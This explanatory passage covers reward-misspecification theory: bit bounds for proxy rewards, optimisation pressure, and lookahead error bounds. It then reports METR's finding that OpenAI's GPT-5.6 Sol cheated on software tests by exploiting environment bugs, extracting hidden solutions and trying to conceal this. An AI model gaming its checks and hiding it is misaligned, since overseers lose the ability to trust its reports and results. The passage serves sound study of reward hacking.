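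The division by α arises because the designer has to fix the reward before the agent finds out which outcomes are attainable. If each safe outcome has a one in a million chance of being attainable, the designer has to identify about a million of them to be reasonably sure of including one that is.

If V† is 0.5, V̄ + σ̄/2 is 0.01 and α is one in a million, then D is 2.3 bits and the proxy needs at least 2.3 million bits. A person's choice between two options supplies at most one bit, so the designer would need at least 2.3 million choices, which is a large but feasible number.

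Marklund and colleagues suggest much larger numbers. For a coding agent, an outcome is a long record of requests, data and logs, which might take terabytes to specify, and the designer might need millions or billions of outcomes. But D depends on the number of bits needed to pick out some safe outcome, which can be far fewer than the number needed to describe one in full. If one outcome in a thousand is safe, ten bits are enough. The number would reach a terabyte only if about one outcome in 2^8,000,000,000,000 were safe. That is conceivable for raw data, since most possible records are noise. Marklund and colleagues give these sizes as illustrations and did not measure any of them.

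The result depends most on the assumption that the rewards of different outcomes are independent. Under this assumption, learning that one blackout is bad gives no information about any other blackout, so a designer can't rule them all out with a general instruction. A second theorem allows groups of outcomes that share a reward, but the groups' rewards are still independent. Marklund and colleagues argue that grouping would not help much, because similar outcomes are probably about equally attainable. However, the bound uses the most attainable group. If "the power grid runs as it does today" were a single group that a capable agent could nearly always bring about, α would be close to 1 and the large multiplier would disappear.

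The designer also cannot correct the reward after the agent starts learning about the environment. In the Atari experiments, too, persistent exploitation appeared only with frozen reward models. Marklund and colleagues discuss continuing feedback as a possible remedy. They also note that today's systems usually run with fixed weights after limited training and do not explicitly maximise an outcome-based reward. Their theorem shows that extreme competence can be enough for disaster under certain conditions, but not that real systems meet them.

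They also prove that limiting how strongly the agent optimises can make a poor proxy useful. If some of the best uninformed policies turn out better than others, then however few bits the designer can supply, the agent can do better than V₀ with some proxy and some level of optimisation pressure. This is consistent with Karwowski and colleagues' account, in which true reward rises before it falls as optimisation gets stronger. The proof doesn't give the designer a way to find that level without measuring true reward.

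### Where more search helps

If the agent adds up the correct rewards and uses the proxy only to rate the final state, searching further makes the proxy matter less. Each extra move of exact search multiplies the largest possible error in the ratings by γ. Singh and Yee's bound on the loss from ratings that are off by at most ε then becomes, for k moves of lookahead,

2γᵏε/(1 − γ)

At γ = 0.9, this falls from 18ε with one move of lookahead to 11.8ε with five and 2.4ε with twenty. Dong and colleagues saw this kind of improvement when they added planning to weak learned values.

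Deeper search does not shrink an error in the reward, because the agent collects that error at every step. If each reward is off by at most δ, the total for any policy can be off by up to δ/(1 − γ), and a perfect optimiser can lose up to 2δ/(1 − γ) of true reward. At γ = 0.9 that is 20δ. A larger network doesn't remove the error, and may only bring the agent closer to the policy that is optimal for the wrong reward.

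If the ratings rank every move correctly, a greedy agent that only compares them cannot exploit them, and further training that preserves the ranking will not make its route worse. But an agent that adds up the same ratings as reward can still go wrong, as it did at (5,3).

### A language model that cheats on its tests

Language models that write and run code often face an automatic check of whether they have completed a task. The check is a proxy for solving the task as intended. In June 2026, METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks and detected cheating at a higher rate than in any other public model it had tested with the same basic agent program. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests*, the model exploited bugs in the test environment, extracted hidden solutions and tried to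 hide what it had done.

METR tried to measure GPT-5.6 Sol's 50% time horizon, the length of task, in human working time, that the model completes half the time. METR normally counts cheating as failure (Transformer, *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*), which gave an estimate of 11.3 hours. Counting cheating as success raised the estimate to over 270 hours (eWeek, *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules*, 2026). METR considers neither figure reliable, and the larger one is beyond the range its tasks can measure, so the 24-fold difference does not measure how much true performance the model lost.

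OpenAI's communications and legal team had to review and approve METR's post. *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Sol sets a coding record* (Buntz, 2026) reports that OpenAI also acknowledges in its documentation that the model cheated on tasks.

As in the toy examples, a capable agent found ways to pass the check without doing the task. The case does not show the rise-and-fall curve, because nobody trained the same model on the same proxy with increasing pressure and tracked the true result. Models differ in their training data, rewards and safeguards as well as their capability, so a higher cheating rate in one model does not establish that capability caused the difference. The test also cannot show whether training had rewarded similar shortcuts or whether the model had learned an aim that diverged from the intended one only in new situations.

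METR's usual scoring works like a corrected reward because it removes the credit for cheating that METR detects. Any cheating METR misses still counts as success and raises the estimate.
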